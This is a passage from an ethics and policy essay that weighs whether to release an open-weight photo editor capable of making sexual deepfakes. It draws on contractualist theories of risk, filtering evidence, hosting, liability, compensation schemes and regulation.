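Taurek saw that this difference matters. He imagines islanders who jointly buy a ship to evacuate them if a volcano erupts. If none of them knows where on the island they will be, they can all agree to send the ship where most people are, because this gives each of them the best chance of rescue. Taurek can accept that policy without adding up anyone's losses. But if most people live in the north and a few in the south, the policy always sends the ship north, and the southerners, like the girls in the second column, have no such reason to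 agree to it.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Johann Frick builds a moral theory on prospects of this kind. His *ex ante* contractualism judges a policy by what each person can expect before anyone knows how things will turn out. An *ex post* contractualist judges it by how badly someone will foreseeably fare. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

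- The first saves every child, but the virus still paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying of the virus because the vaccine fails.
- The third saves 999,000 children unharmed and is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names are known.

Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first and the first to the third. To defend the second, he considers each child separately. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to a child on average and the first is worth 8. Someone who cared only about any one of the children would therefore choose the second vaccine for that child. An ex post contractualist chooses the first, because the second will almost certainly fail to save somebody, whose complaint will be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed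 leg.

Most people who compare the vaccines will probably agree with Frick. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, but Rüger reports that Scanlon has since changed his mind and credits Frick's work.

Frick's method would approve the photo editor if the risk were spread evenly. It wouldn't approve the actual editor, because a girl who expects to lose $250 has a stronger objection than a user who would miss out on $20. The strict version of the method can also produce odd results. If one user were sure to gain $5,000, that user would have a stronger claim than any of the 3 million girls, and the method would approve the release because of that user alone.

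Spreading a risk differs from spreading a loss. The second editor described at the start will cost each of 300 million people exactly $2.50, and nobody suffers badly. People who judge ex ante see no difference between that editor and one that gives everyone a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $25,000. People who judge ex post do, but they treat the evenly spread risk like the photo editor, because both have 30,000 victims. Neither method is sufficient for a reviewer who worries both about risk concentrated on some people, which is the ex ante concern, and about loss concentrated on whoever is unlucky, which is the ex post concern.

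### Known victims and statistical victims

Rüger argues that judging ex ante gives too much importance to what the decision-maker happens to know. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot the one hostage whose box is not bulletproof, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive but be slightly disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, an ex ante contractualist spares her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of dying under the first option, and their prospects average 9.62 out of 10, compared with 9.52 under the second. An ex ante contractualist would then let one person die to save the others from a minor harm, only because nobody can see who that person is.

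A company could exploit this by never investigating whom abusers target. It could then honestly describe the photo editor's risk as 1 in 10,000 for everyone, and the release would seem to be in each person's interest. Frick allows a decision-maker to act without information that would be unreasonably hard to get. But the company could not use that excuse, because it could easily find out that most victims of sexual image abuse are women and girls.

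Frick also gives priority to identified people over statistical ones. In one of his cases, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner called Jones, or spend the money on safety work that would reduce a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and so has a stronger claim than anyone whose risk would fall by two percentage points.

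Francis thinks this preference becomes indefensible when the numbers grow. In one hypothetical case, a lottery will kill 800 randomly selected people out of 8 million New Yorkers, and a rescuer can save them only by letting one named Californian die. The ex ante view favours saving the Californian because each New Yorker faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk.

The same reasoning could distort a developer's safety budget. Suppose the company can either protect one actress whom abusers are certain to target or pay for the filter that prevents 27,000 cases. The actress stands to lose $25,000. The filter reduces each girl's expected loss by only $225, so someone who judged strictly ex ante would protect the actress.

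Frick replies that claims are only one part of morality, and that the effect on people's well-being can be decisive when many more lives are at stake. Francis objects that the well-being part would itself have to count deaths without letting headaches outweigh them. Anyone who could specify how would already have a workable form of limited aggregation and would not need the part about claims. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, instead uses the ex ante method when people's claims do not conflict and the ex post method when they do. Combined with Voorhoeve's test, this approach would permit the evenly spread release and reject the unrestricted photo editor.

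Not knowing who the victims are doesn't seem to make harming them less wrong. Norcross imagines a president who is about to execute two prisoners and sets up a random device to spare one of them. An official unplugs the device, and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, yet the official has done something as bad as killing one person. Likewise, the company can't excuse the 30,000 added cases by saying that nobody will ever know which of the 75,000 victims they are.

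### Small risks repeated many times

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) again argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death, this time by considering risk. One death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because that would kill five people on average. Most people would accept that risk to avoid a day-long headache. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million such headaches.

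An ex ante contractualist can accept the second comparison when the people who run the risk are the same people who avoid the headaches, without being committed to letting someone else die for their comfort. The argument still challenges the view that small benefits can never justify a death, since people often take such risks for their own convenience.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that cases involving risk rule out any adequate form of limited aggregation. The photo editor can show how a conflict arises over a series of decisions. Suppose the company decides about each user separately. Giving one more person the editor is worth $20 to that person and adds 0.0006 victims on average. For each of the 3 million girls and young women, this adds a risk of 1 in 5 billion, or an expected loss of a two-thousandth of a cent. If claims are discounted by their probability,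 the $20 is certainly relevant and easily wins. The company therefore approves all 50 million users and ends up with 30,000 added victims, although Voorhoeve's test would have rejected the same release as a single decision.

In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies that Horton's problem doesn't depend on risk, because the same conflict arises when every outcome is certain. Wu blames some principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and argues that limited aggregationists have independent reasons to reject them.

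A release reviewer can avoid this particular series by considering all the users together. James makes a similar point about driving. The chance that one trip to the shop will kill someone may be too small for the driver to consider, but a regulator who knows the pattern over thousands of trips may have to consider it. The company's position is more like the regulator's, because a single decision gives the editor to all 50 million users.

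### Abuse by someone else

In most of these examples the decision-maker either rescues people or harms them directly. A developer that publishes weights does neither. Someone else chooses to make the sexual image, and the developer may have forbidden it. Many people think enabling a harm is less serious than doing it, particularly if the person who does it is free to choose otherwise.

How much a company discounts the harm it enables can change which editor has the larger net gain in an otherwise unweighted sum. With enabled harm counted in full, the filtered editor has a net gain of $825 million and the unrestricted one $250 million. With enabled harm counted at a tenth of its value, the filtered editor's net gain is $892.5 million and the unrestricted one's is $925 million. The unrestricted editor has the larger net gain when enabled harm counts for less than about 15% of its full value.

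The same discount would barely affect limited aggregation. A tenth of $25,000 is $2,500, still more than a hundred times a user's $20 gain, and we would hardly sympathise with someone who put that gain first. To ignore the victims altogether, the company would have to claim that enabled harm never counts against a benefit. Norcross rejects a similar claim about killing and letting die. He imagines a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth unless a markswoman shoots one innocent man. If killing were always worse than letting any number of people die, she would have to let everyone die, including him.

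The company also has a weaker excuse because it expects the harm. A shop that sells one kitchen knife has no reason to expect a stabbing, but the company expects 30,000 additional victims and could prevent 27,000 of those cases with a filter. The abusers are still to blame for what they do, but the company is responsible for choosing the version that makes abuse easier.

### Consent, people who never use the product, and rights

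Everyday life includes many risks to people who gain nothing from them. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Each of the ten million people living under the flight paths has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will suffer one. Someone who judges ex post, by the harm people actually suffer, would seem to have to ban air travel, which few people would accept.

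Someone can consistently accept air travel and reject the photo editor. The editor adds a risk of 1 in 100 in a single year, ten thousand times Jeb's lifetime risk. That risk comes from deliberate abuse and falls on people who never agreed to it. A girl can't avoid the risk by refusing to use the editor, and if she does use it, she expects to gain only $20. The abusers also choose victims largely by sex, whereas debris can fall on anyone who lives under a flight path.

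Some people would therefore say that these harms must never be traded for benefits. On this view, making a sexual image of a girl violates her rights, and no amount of convenience to other people can justify helping somebody do it. The view also implies that abusers' gains should not count as a benefit. Excluding them would barely change the total. If each of the 75,000 victims had a different abuser, the abusers' gains would be $1.5 million of the $1,000 million.

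An absolute ban on enabling such violations would also rule out the filtered editor, which adds 3,000 victims. It would be hard to exempt phone cameras, messaging services and ordinary photo-editing programs, which all enable some abuse. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises this problem for non-aggregative principles in general. Virtually all unintended harm comes from ordinary activities that carry some risk, and Fried argues that these principles would forbid every action if people applied them consistently.

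Fried's objection is a good reason not to demand zero abuse, but it doesn't show that the only alternative is to let any sufficiently large gain outweigh the harm to victims. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding serious physical harm takes priority over providing benefits because such harm impairs people's ability to pursue their own aims. An image that makes a girl leave school could be said to do the same. A developer that accepted this priority could publish a useful tool that some people will abuse, but it would need a serious reason for leaving out a precaution. An extra $2 for each user is a poor reason to publish the unrestricted editor instead of the filtered one.

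Rights can also conflict, for instance if withholding a model leaves hospital patients exposed to deliberate attacks. The company could not then decide by putting rights ahead of benefits, because people on both sides would need protection.

### What each view says about the photo editor

The table applies each view to the original figures, leaving out the patients and the users who gain $5,000. It compares each release with no release.

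| View | Unrestricted, risk spread evenly | Unrestricted, actual risk | Filtered, actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Release | Release | Release |
| No aggregation, judged ex post | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| No aggregation, judged ex ante | Release | Withhold | Withhold, narrowly |
| Limited aggregation, judged ex post | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Limited aggregation, judged ex ante | Release | Depends on whether $20 is relevant to $250 | Release |
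| Absolute ban on enabling abuse | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

A reviewer who had to choose between the two versions would pick the filtered one on any of these views, unless she used full aggregation and heavily discounted harm that the release enables. She can therefore usually reject the unrestricted editor without deciding whether small gains may be added together. Choosing between publishing the filtered editor and publishing nothing is harder.

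The fifth row shows how much the decision can depend on whether harm is discounted for risk. With the unrestricted editor, a victim's loss is 1,250 times a user's gain when judged ex post, but a girl's expected loss is only 12.5 times that gain when judged ex ante. A reviewer who could sympathise with a user for keeping $20 instead of sparing a stranger a 1 in 100 risk of abuse would add up the users' gains and approve the release. Many people would find that user selfish, and a reviewer who agreed would not count the gains and would reject the release. With the filtered editor, each girl expects to lose $25 and each user gains $18. These amounts are close enough that the users' gains clearly count, and their $900 million total outweighs the $75 million of expected harm.

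Without aggregation, the same two figures lead to the opposite answer, because $25 is more than $18. If a better filter reduced the number of victims the editor added from 3,000 to 2,000, each girl's expected loss would fall to $16.67, and an ex ante contractualist could approve the release too.

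## Choosing a release option and compensating those harmed

Compared with no release, the unrestricted photo editor has a net gain of $250 million, and the filtered version has a net gain of $825 million. Moving from the filtered version to the unrestricted one gives users another $100 million but costs victims another $675 million, so even a reviewer who simply adds up dollars should choose the filtered version.

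### Comparing each option with the next

Comparing a popular product with no release doesn't tell a reviewer much, because the product will often come out ahead. It is better to rank the options by harm and ask what each step adds. Suppose the company could also keep the editor on its own servers. The gain would be $17 per user, because some people can't or won't upload private photographs, and abusers would harm 600 more people before the company closed their accounts.

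| Step | Added gain to users | Added victims | Added harm | Net change | Users' gain per added victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no release to hosted access | $850 million | 600 | $15 million | +$835 million | $1.4 million |
| From hosted access to filtered open weights | $50 million | 2,400 | $60 million | −$10 million | $20,800 |
| From filtered to unrestricted open weights | $100 million | 27,000 | $675 million | −$575 million | $3,700 |

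On an unweighted sum, a step is worth taking only if the figure in the last column exceeds the loss to one victim. If that loss is $25,000, the company should stop at hosted access, and if it is $20,000, the company should publish the filtered weights. The choice between hosted access and filtered weights is close enough that a small change in the assumed $17 would reverse it, but the choice between filtered and unrestricted weights isn't close.

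Tse and colleagues write that the question is often which release channel to use, not whether to release. Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers who want to open a model, requiring credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

A cheap, effective filter removes most of the conflict between methods, because the option with the highest sum is also much safer for the affected group. The conflict would return if the filter prevented only 3,000 of the 30,000 added cases and still cost each user $2. The filtered editor would then have a net gain of $225 million, less than the unrestricted one. If hosting were impossible, unrestricted release would have the highest unweighted sum, but a ceiling of 1 in 500 on added risk would rule out both versions.

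The conflict also returns if the filter makes the editor much less useful. Preventing 27,000 cases is worth $675 million, or $13.50 per user. If filtering cut each user's gain from $20 to $5, the $15 loss would outweigh that benefit and the unrestricted editor would again have the higher total, but anyone who cared about the risk to each girl would still want the filter.

Some harmful uses need the same abilities as the good ones. A model that can find software weaknesses for owners to repair can also find them for a criminal. Kamachee and colleagues point out that making a sexual image of a person with their consent takes much the same abilities as making one without it. A filter can't detect consent, so it has to remove both uses or neither.

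### Stable Diffusion 2 and its critics

In November 2022, three months after it published the first version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI used an automatic filter to remove adult material from the training data for version 2. A model that can generate both children and pornography can generate sexual images of children. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to choose which of the two to prevent, according to Fortune (2022).

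The filter seems to have worked. Kamachee and colleagues searched the model repository Civitai for three sexual terms and found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2. Users had shared 37,075 variants of version 1 tagged as sexual, but only 186 of version 2.

Those counts overstate the filter's effect, because much of the fall in sexual use came from a fall in all use. Version 1 had 49 sexual variants for every 100 non-sexual ones, and version 2 had 20. These ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual variants of version 1 and only about 930 of version 2. The drop from 49 to 20 is a better guide to the filter's effect, though Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in the model's design and in users' tastes may have contributed.

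Artnet News reported that angry users accused the company of censoring the model and taking control away from them. Some also had a practical complaint, because the filter had made it harder to generate people of any kind. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.1 came out within weeks with a less aggressive filter that removed fewer pictures by mistake.

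Besides the filter, users complained that they could no longer imitate certain artists by typing their names. Some assumed that the company had removed those artists' work, but Mostaque said the cause was a change in the component that interprets text, The Decoder reported. Not all the anger, or all the lost users, should therefore be attributed to the removal of sexual images.

Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual material for its next main model, SDXL, in July 2023. Civitai soon had 69 sexual variants of SDXL for every 100 others. Version 1 had stayed available throughout, so users who disliked the filter could keep using that version. A developer that adds a filter while its unfiltered model is still available can lose customers without sparing many victims. Filtering should achieve more when a developer does it before anyone has published an unfiltered model of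 similar quality.

The opposite choice is to filter out images of children instead of pornography. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found that current methods for doing this gave limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. They also made the models worse at generating harmless pictures related to children.

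### How well filtering lasts

Most of the recent evidence on filtering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of medium-sized models. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a second program checked some of those. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering needs to be combined with other defences.

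The people most likely to lose from a filter are those who need related abilities, such as biologists who work close to the forbidden subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, while keeping knowledge of biology. Removing individual words and word fragments from the training data preserved more biology than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medicine. In their largest models, removing words and fragments set back medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. These models were small by current standards, but the effect grew with model size.

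Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by suppressing medical knowledge during training. Their model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data for models that biologists use to study proteins. The models got worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, but a person with the right data and modest computing resources could restore what was missing. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering outlasts other safeguards, since even the most durable safeguard available can still fail to stop a capable, determined person.

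Safeguards added after training, such as teaching a model to refuse, are generally easier to remove, and casual abusers can download copies that someone else has already altered. The company's estimate of 3,000 added victims should include people targeted with these copies.

A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence that the model can't produce harmful content. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from the data for its Wan 2.1 video model, but Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan models had become the leading open models for sexual video on Civitai. None of the technical reports they read for ten popular open video models mentioned a staged release or safeguards added after training. A reviewer needs test results from the finished model, including tests in which experts have tried to undo its safeguards.

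Developers may eventually not have to choose between a filtered model and a full one. Some researchers train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest. The main attraction, which Maiwald and colleagues mention, is that the developer could then offer the complete model to trusted users. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated this method only at small scale.

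### Hosting and age limits

A host can use controls that stop working once a model's weights are published. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious users. These controls help only if the host is willing to use them, as the Grok episode showed.

Hosting can restrain abuse even when a company allows sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues compared how often video models were mentioned in sexual and non-sexual Reddit forums in November 2025, before the Grok episode. Grok's video model's share of mentions in sexual forums was 0.58 times its share in non-sexual forums, compared with 1.39 times for Wan. The ratio doesn't measure abuse, since many of the videos may not show real people.

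Keeping a model on the developer's servers most disadvantages people who need privacy, lack a reliable internet connection or want to adapt the model. A developer can reduce some of these losses. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving researchers and auditors deeper access without publishing the weights, and opening some models only after society has better defences. Neither measure helps an activist who is afraid to send her questions to a company.

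Age limits also require hosting, because nobody can check the age of someone who runs a model at home. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill, so an age limit could prevent some abuse as well as protect young users. In November 2025 Character.AI, which hosts role-play chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them.

A broad age limit can be wasteful. Suppose 5 million users of the hosted photo editor are minors, who commit 400 of the 600 added cases. Barring them would prevent $10 million of harm and cost them $85 million. Barring them only from changing people's bodies and clothes in photographs could prevent the same harm for $5 million, if each minor lost $1. The company would also have to check ages, which inconveniences adults and excludes those who have no identity document or don't want to hand one over.

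### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 is a recent example of giving selected users a model first. Its developer, Z.ai, announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

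GLM-5.3 posed a greater risk than GLM-5.2. It scored 54.4 on a test of developing attacks from real vulnerabilities, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai said this ability had grown faster than expected, although it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. GLM models had also helped defenders by finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

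Two weeks is enough time to repair some known flaws in major software, but not for every clinic that uses the software to install the repairs. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. A stronger policy would make publication depend on a result, such as the share of critical flaws that maintainers have repaired.

GLM-5.3's licence places few demands on users. Only organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service must undergo a security review, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This spares small companies the paperwork, but criminals would ignore the requirement even if it applied to them.

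A head start lets a software company repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it would do less for the photo editor's victims, who have no equivalent repair to make to their photographs. Early access could help schools, helplines and social networks prepare to recognise the images and respond to complaints, which would be useful alongside a filter but a poor substitute for one.

### What hosting sites can do

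In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Kamachee and colleagues report that users responded by saving more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploading them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

This partial failure doesn't show that such bans are useless. Kamachee and colleagues compare them with measures against piracy, citing a 2023 study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the material. A teenager acting on impulse may be easier to deter than a practised pirate.

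A ban on models of named people affects few ordinary users, but it does not cover general-purpose editors, which need no separate version for each victim. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could require people who upload models to describe their training data and any protections against intimate images of identifiable people. Honest uploaders would do most of that work, and the sites would still have to check whether the answers were true.

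### Who bears the cost of a safeguard

The filter costs users an average of $2 each, but a small group could bear much of the total. Suppose 100,000 artists, sex educators and medical illustrators each lose $500 because the filtered editor draws the human body badly. They would bear half of the $100 million cost, and every other user would lose about $1.

The reviewer should count these losses separately, as she would the victims' losses. They don't justify releasing the unrestricted editor, because the total is still far below $675 million. But the company could reduce them at little cost, for example by vetting these users and letting them work with a fuller version on its own servers. A teacher at a large hospital would probably pass the vetting easily, but an unknown artist or a volunteer who teaches sex education in a hostile country might not.

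Security safeguards can fail the same way. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face could use an open model, GLM-5.2, when hosted ones refused to help, but a company with less expertise might have had no alternative. Vetting schemes for security researchers should therefore include small organisations and be able to approve people during an emergency.

Safeguards cost developers money as well. Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may burden small developers and academics more than large companies. A university laboratory may not be able to host a model for six months while it watches for abuse. If regulators required staged release of everyone, they would favour the companies that already dominate the market. Shared testing services, or lighter requirements for models that can do little harm, would reduce this problem.

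### Making the developer pay

The Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't require the winners to pay the losers. If they had to, the company would have a strong reason to choose the filtered editor. After covering the added victims' losses, each user would keep $5 with the unrestricted version and $16.50 with the filtered one.

Lawsuits are one way to make a developer pay, but they work only if enough victims win, and many never report the abuse, let alone sue. If the company paid a tenth of the losses, users would keep $18.50 with the unrestricted editor and $17.85 with the filtered one, so the unrestricted editor would again look better. The filtered editor looks better only if the company pays at least 15% of the losses.

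Those who do sue must show that the developer caused their loss. All 75,000 victims could prove that somebody used the unrestricted editor, but 45,000 of them would have been targeted anyway. How a court deals with this makes an enormous difference:

- If each victim must show that she would probably have been spared without the release, they all lose, because the chance is only 40%. The company pays nothing.
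- If the court awards each victim 40% of her loss, she gets $10,000 and the company pays $750 million, exactly the harm that the release added.
- If the court refuses to hear that another tool would have done the same damage, the company pays all the losses, or $1,875 million.

There is a precedent for dividing liability when individual causes are uncertain. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy sue its manufacturers, even if the women couldn't identify which company had made the pills. Each company's share of the damages depended on its share of the market.

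People harmed by hosted AI models have begun to sue the companies that run them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and the parties settled in January 2026. That same month, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexual images of her that Grok had made. The Garcia settlement set no precedent, so much of the law remains uncertain.

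Open weights make a lawsuit harder because different parties may train, alter, distribute and run the model. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful changes after release as an open question. A 2025 Arkansas law partly settles this by letting the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if it lacked "reasonable safeguards", as Kamachee and colleagues note.

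Such a rule encourages filtering, but it may leave the filtered editor's 3,000 added victims uncompensated. If the filter counts as a reasonable safeguard, the company owes them nothing under that rule. They would lose $75 million so that other people could gain $900 million. Compensating them would require a scheme that pays even when no one was careless.

### Paying without proof of fault

Governments already run such schemes for vaccines. Almost everybody benefits from vaccination, but a very few suffer serious injuries from it. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, collects a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If her injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. It has paid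 out more than $5 billion.

Whether such a scheme helps anyone depends on its details. A separate American programme for COVID-19 vaccines has a higher standard of proof and a one-year deadline for claims. By mid-2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims and compensated only a few dozen people.

A similar scheme for the filtered photo editor would need $75 million a year, or $1.50 from each user. Its administrators could presume that a sexual fake came from an AI tool, so the victim would not have to prove which one. But 48,000 victims could claim, and nobody could tell which 45,000 of them abusers would have targeted even without the release. If they all shared the $75 million equally, each would receive about $1,560, or 6% of her loss. Compensating them all in full would cost $1,200 million, more than the filtered editor's users gain.

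A levy could make every toolmaker contribute in proportion to the harm its product does, but many undressing apps have anonymous owners, so taxpayers or more reputable companies would have to cover those owners' share. The levy should also be higher for a more dangerous product. If the company paid $1.50 per user whichever editor it published, it would have no reason under the scheme to choose the one with the filter.

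The comparison with vaccines has a moral limit. A vaccinated person accepts a small risk partly for her own protection, whereas the photo editor's victims get almost nothing from it and someone abuses them on purpose. A closer model is the fund that the US Congress set up in 2018 for victims of child sexual abuse images. A victim can choose a single payment, originally $35,000, instead of seeking money from each of the many people who traded the images. Convicted offenders finance the fund, so it depends on the police catching them.

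When weights are released for free, there is no sale to tax. The developer could pay into a fund before release or buy insurance, which would also give an insurer a reason to examine the filter. But the files stay in circulation for years, and the developer may go bankrupt or earn nothing from the model. A government could instead charge large businesses that sell services built on open models. Z.ai's $10 billion threshold shows that a licence can single out such businesses, although Z.ai asks them for a security review, not money. People who benefit privately would still pay nothing, and a public fund would have to cover the rest.

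### Removal duties and bans

Money can pay for counselling, a lawyer or a change of school, but it can't make classmates forget an image. Some victims would regard a payment from the company as an insult, and many want the image to disappear before anything else.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, social networks and similar platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

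The law's 48-hour deadline for removal starts only when the victim finds the image and complains, and 48 hours is long enough for an image to spread through a school. If classmates share it privately, it may never appear on a platform that has to act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that the law has too few protections against false complaints, so platforms may delete lawful pictures to be safe. The photo editor's developer also pays nothing for removal, because the duty falls on the platforms that show the images.

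European rules apply at an earlier stage, to the AI system itself. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, exempting systems with effective measures to prevent this. In May, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban to the EU's AI Act and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under such a rule, the unrestricted editor would be illegal however much its users gained. The filtered one might be lawful, depending on whether regulators considered a removable filter effective.

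Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been a crime in Britain since February 2026. Sexual images of children were already illegal. In January 2026, the government said it would ban the supply of tools designed to undress people in images. A ban defined by a tool's purpose would cover a dedicated undressing app but probably not a general photo editor, even if the editor did more harm.

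## Who makes the judgement and what the record should show

Where no law forbids a release, the developer usually decides. It knows more about the model than anyone else, but it also earns money from the release, and most of the harm may fall on people who have never bought anything from it.

### What the developer stands to lose

In Commey's model, a developer that considers only its own interests picks the release option with the highest value of

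U = π − χJ

where π (pi) is its profit, J is the harm the option does, and χ (chi) is the share of that harm the developer bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

Suppose the company would earn $50 million in a year from services built on the unrestricted photo editor and $45 million from services built on the filtered one. Its choice then depends on χ:

| Share of the harm the company bears (χ) | U, unrestricted, $ million | U, filtered, $ million | What the company publishes |
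|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | Unrestricted version |
| 0.5% | 46.3 | 44.6 | Unrestricted version |
| 1% | 42.5 | 44.3 | Filtered version |
| 10% | −25 | 37.5 | Filtered version |
| 100% | −700 | −30 | Neither |

The filter costs the company only $5 million, so it would choose the filter if it bore as little as 0.75% of the harm. If it bore all the harm, it would withhold even the filtered editor, which has a net gain of $825 million for everyone together, because the company collects only $45 million while its users gain $900 million. Developers that give weights away are especially likely to be in this position.

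The share of losses that the company bears also varies between groups. If the editor leaked customers' bank details, those customers might leave or demand refunds, and the company might bear a fifth of their losses. Girls who have never used the editor have no subscriptions to cancel, so the company might bear only 0.5% of their losses. In that case, $750 million of harm to those girls would cost the company $3.75 million, less than the $4 million it would lose from $20 million of harm to its customers.

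Companies seem to respond quickly when customers complain. Stability AI loosened its image filter within weeks of users' complaints. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after they protested. Public anger can also lead a company to act on behalf of people who aren't its customers, as when X restricted Grok in January 2026, but by then the chatbot had made millions of images.

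Profit can also favour too much restriction. Commey points out that hosting protects subscription revenue and gives the developer data about its users, whether or not it prevents any harm. If hosting the photo editor earned $70 million, the company would host it at any value of χ, which would incidentally protect girls and young women. The same motive could lead a company to withhold the weights of a security model that small hospitals need to run on their own machines.

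### Which groups organise

People who expect to lose from a release can put pressure on the developer or on politicians. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups do this and others with more at stake in total do not. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing, so in a large group most people leave the work to others. A small group is more likely to act, because one member may gain enough to make running the campaign alone worthwhile.

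On Olson's theory, the company is the one likely to act, because it needs nobody else's help, even though it has only $5 million at stake in the filter. The 3 million girls and young women together have $675 million at stake. But nobody knows before the release which of them will be victims, so each has an expected stake of only $225 and little reason to spend much on a campaign. People often shorten the theory to the rule that concentrated interests defeat diffuse ones. That rule would seem to favour the victims if they were known in advance, since the filter saves each victim it protects $25,000 and costs each user $2.

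After the release, the victims are fewer and each has lost a great deal, but they are scattered across thousands of schools and don't know one another. A victim who campaigns has to attach her name to an image she wants people to forget.

Some people who have been harmed campaign publicly despite the stigma. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas spread fake nude images of her in 2023, and she campaigned for the law that became the Take It Down Act. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists facing stigma and serious illness pushed American drug regulators to speed up access to experimental treatments, and they later won seats on committees that planned trials. But many of these activists were adults who lived in the same few cities and already had organisations to join, advantages that schoolgirls targeted with fake images rarely have.

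Charities can speak for victims who want to stay anonymous, but they can do little to speed up a campaign. The Take It Down Act became law about a year and a half after the images of Berry appeared, and a campaign that long comes too late to stop a company from publishing weights.

### Who should have the final say

Developers can act faster than anyone else because they have the test results and can delay a launch the same day, whereas a regulator that had to approve every model might spend months on harmless ones. But a developer also has the interests in Commey's formula, and even Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doesn't think one person should decide. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Directors can restrain a hurried chief executive,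 but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect Meta's directors.

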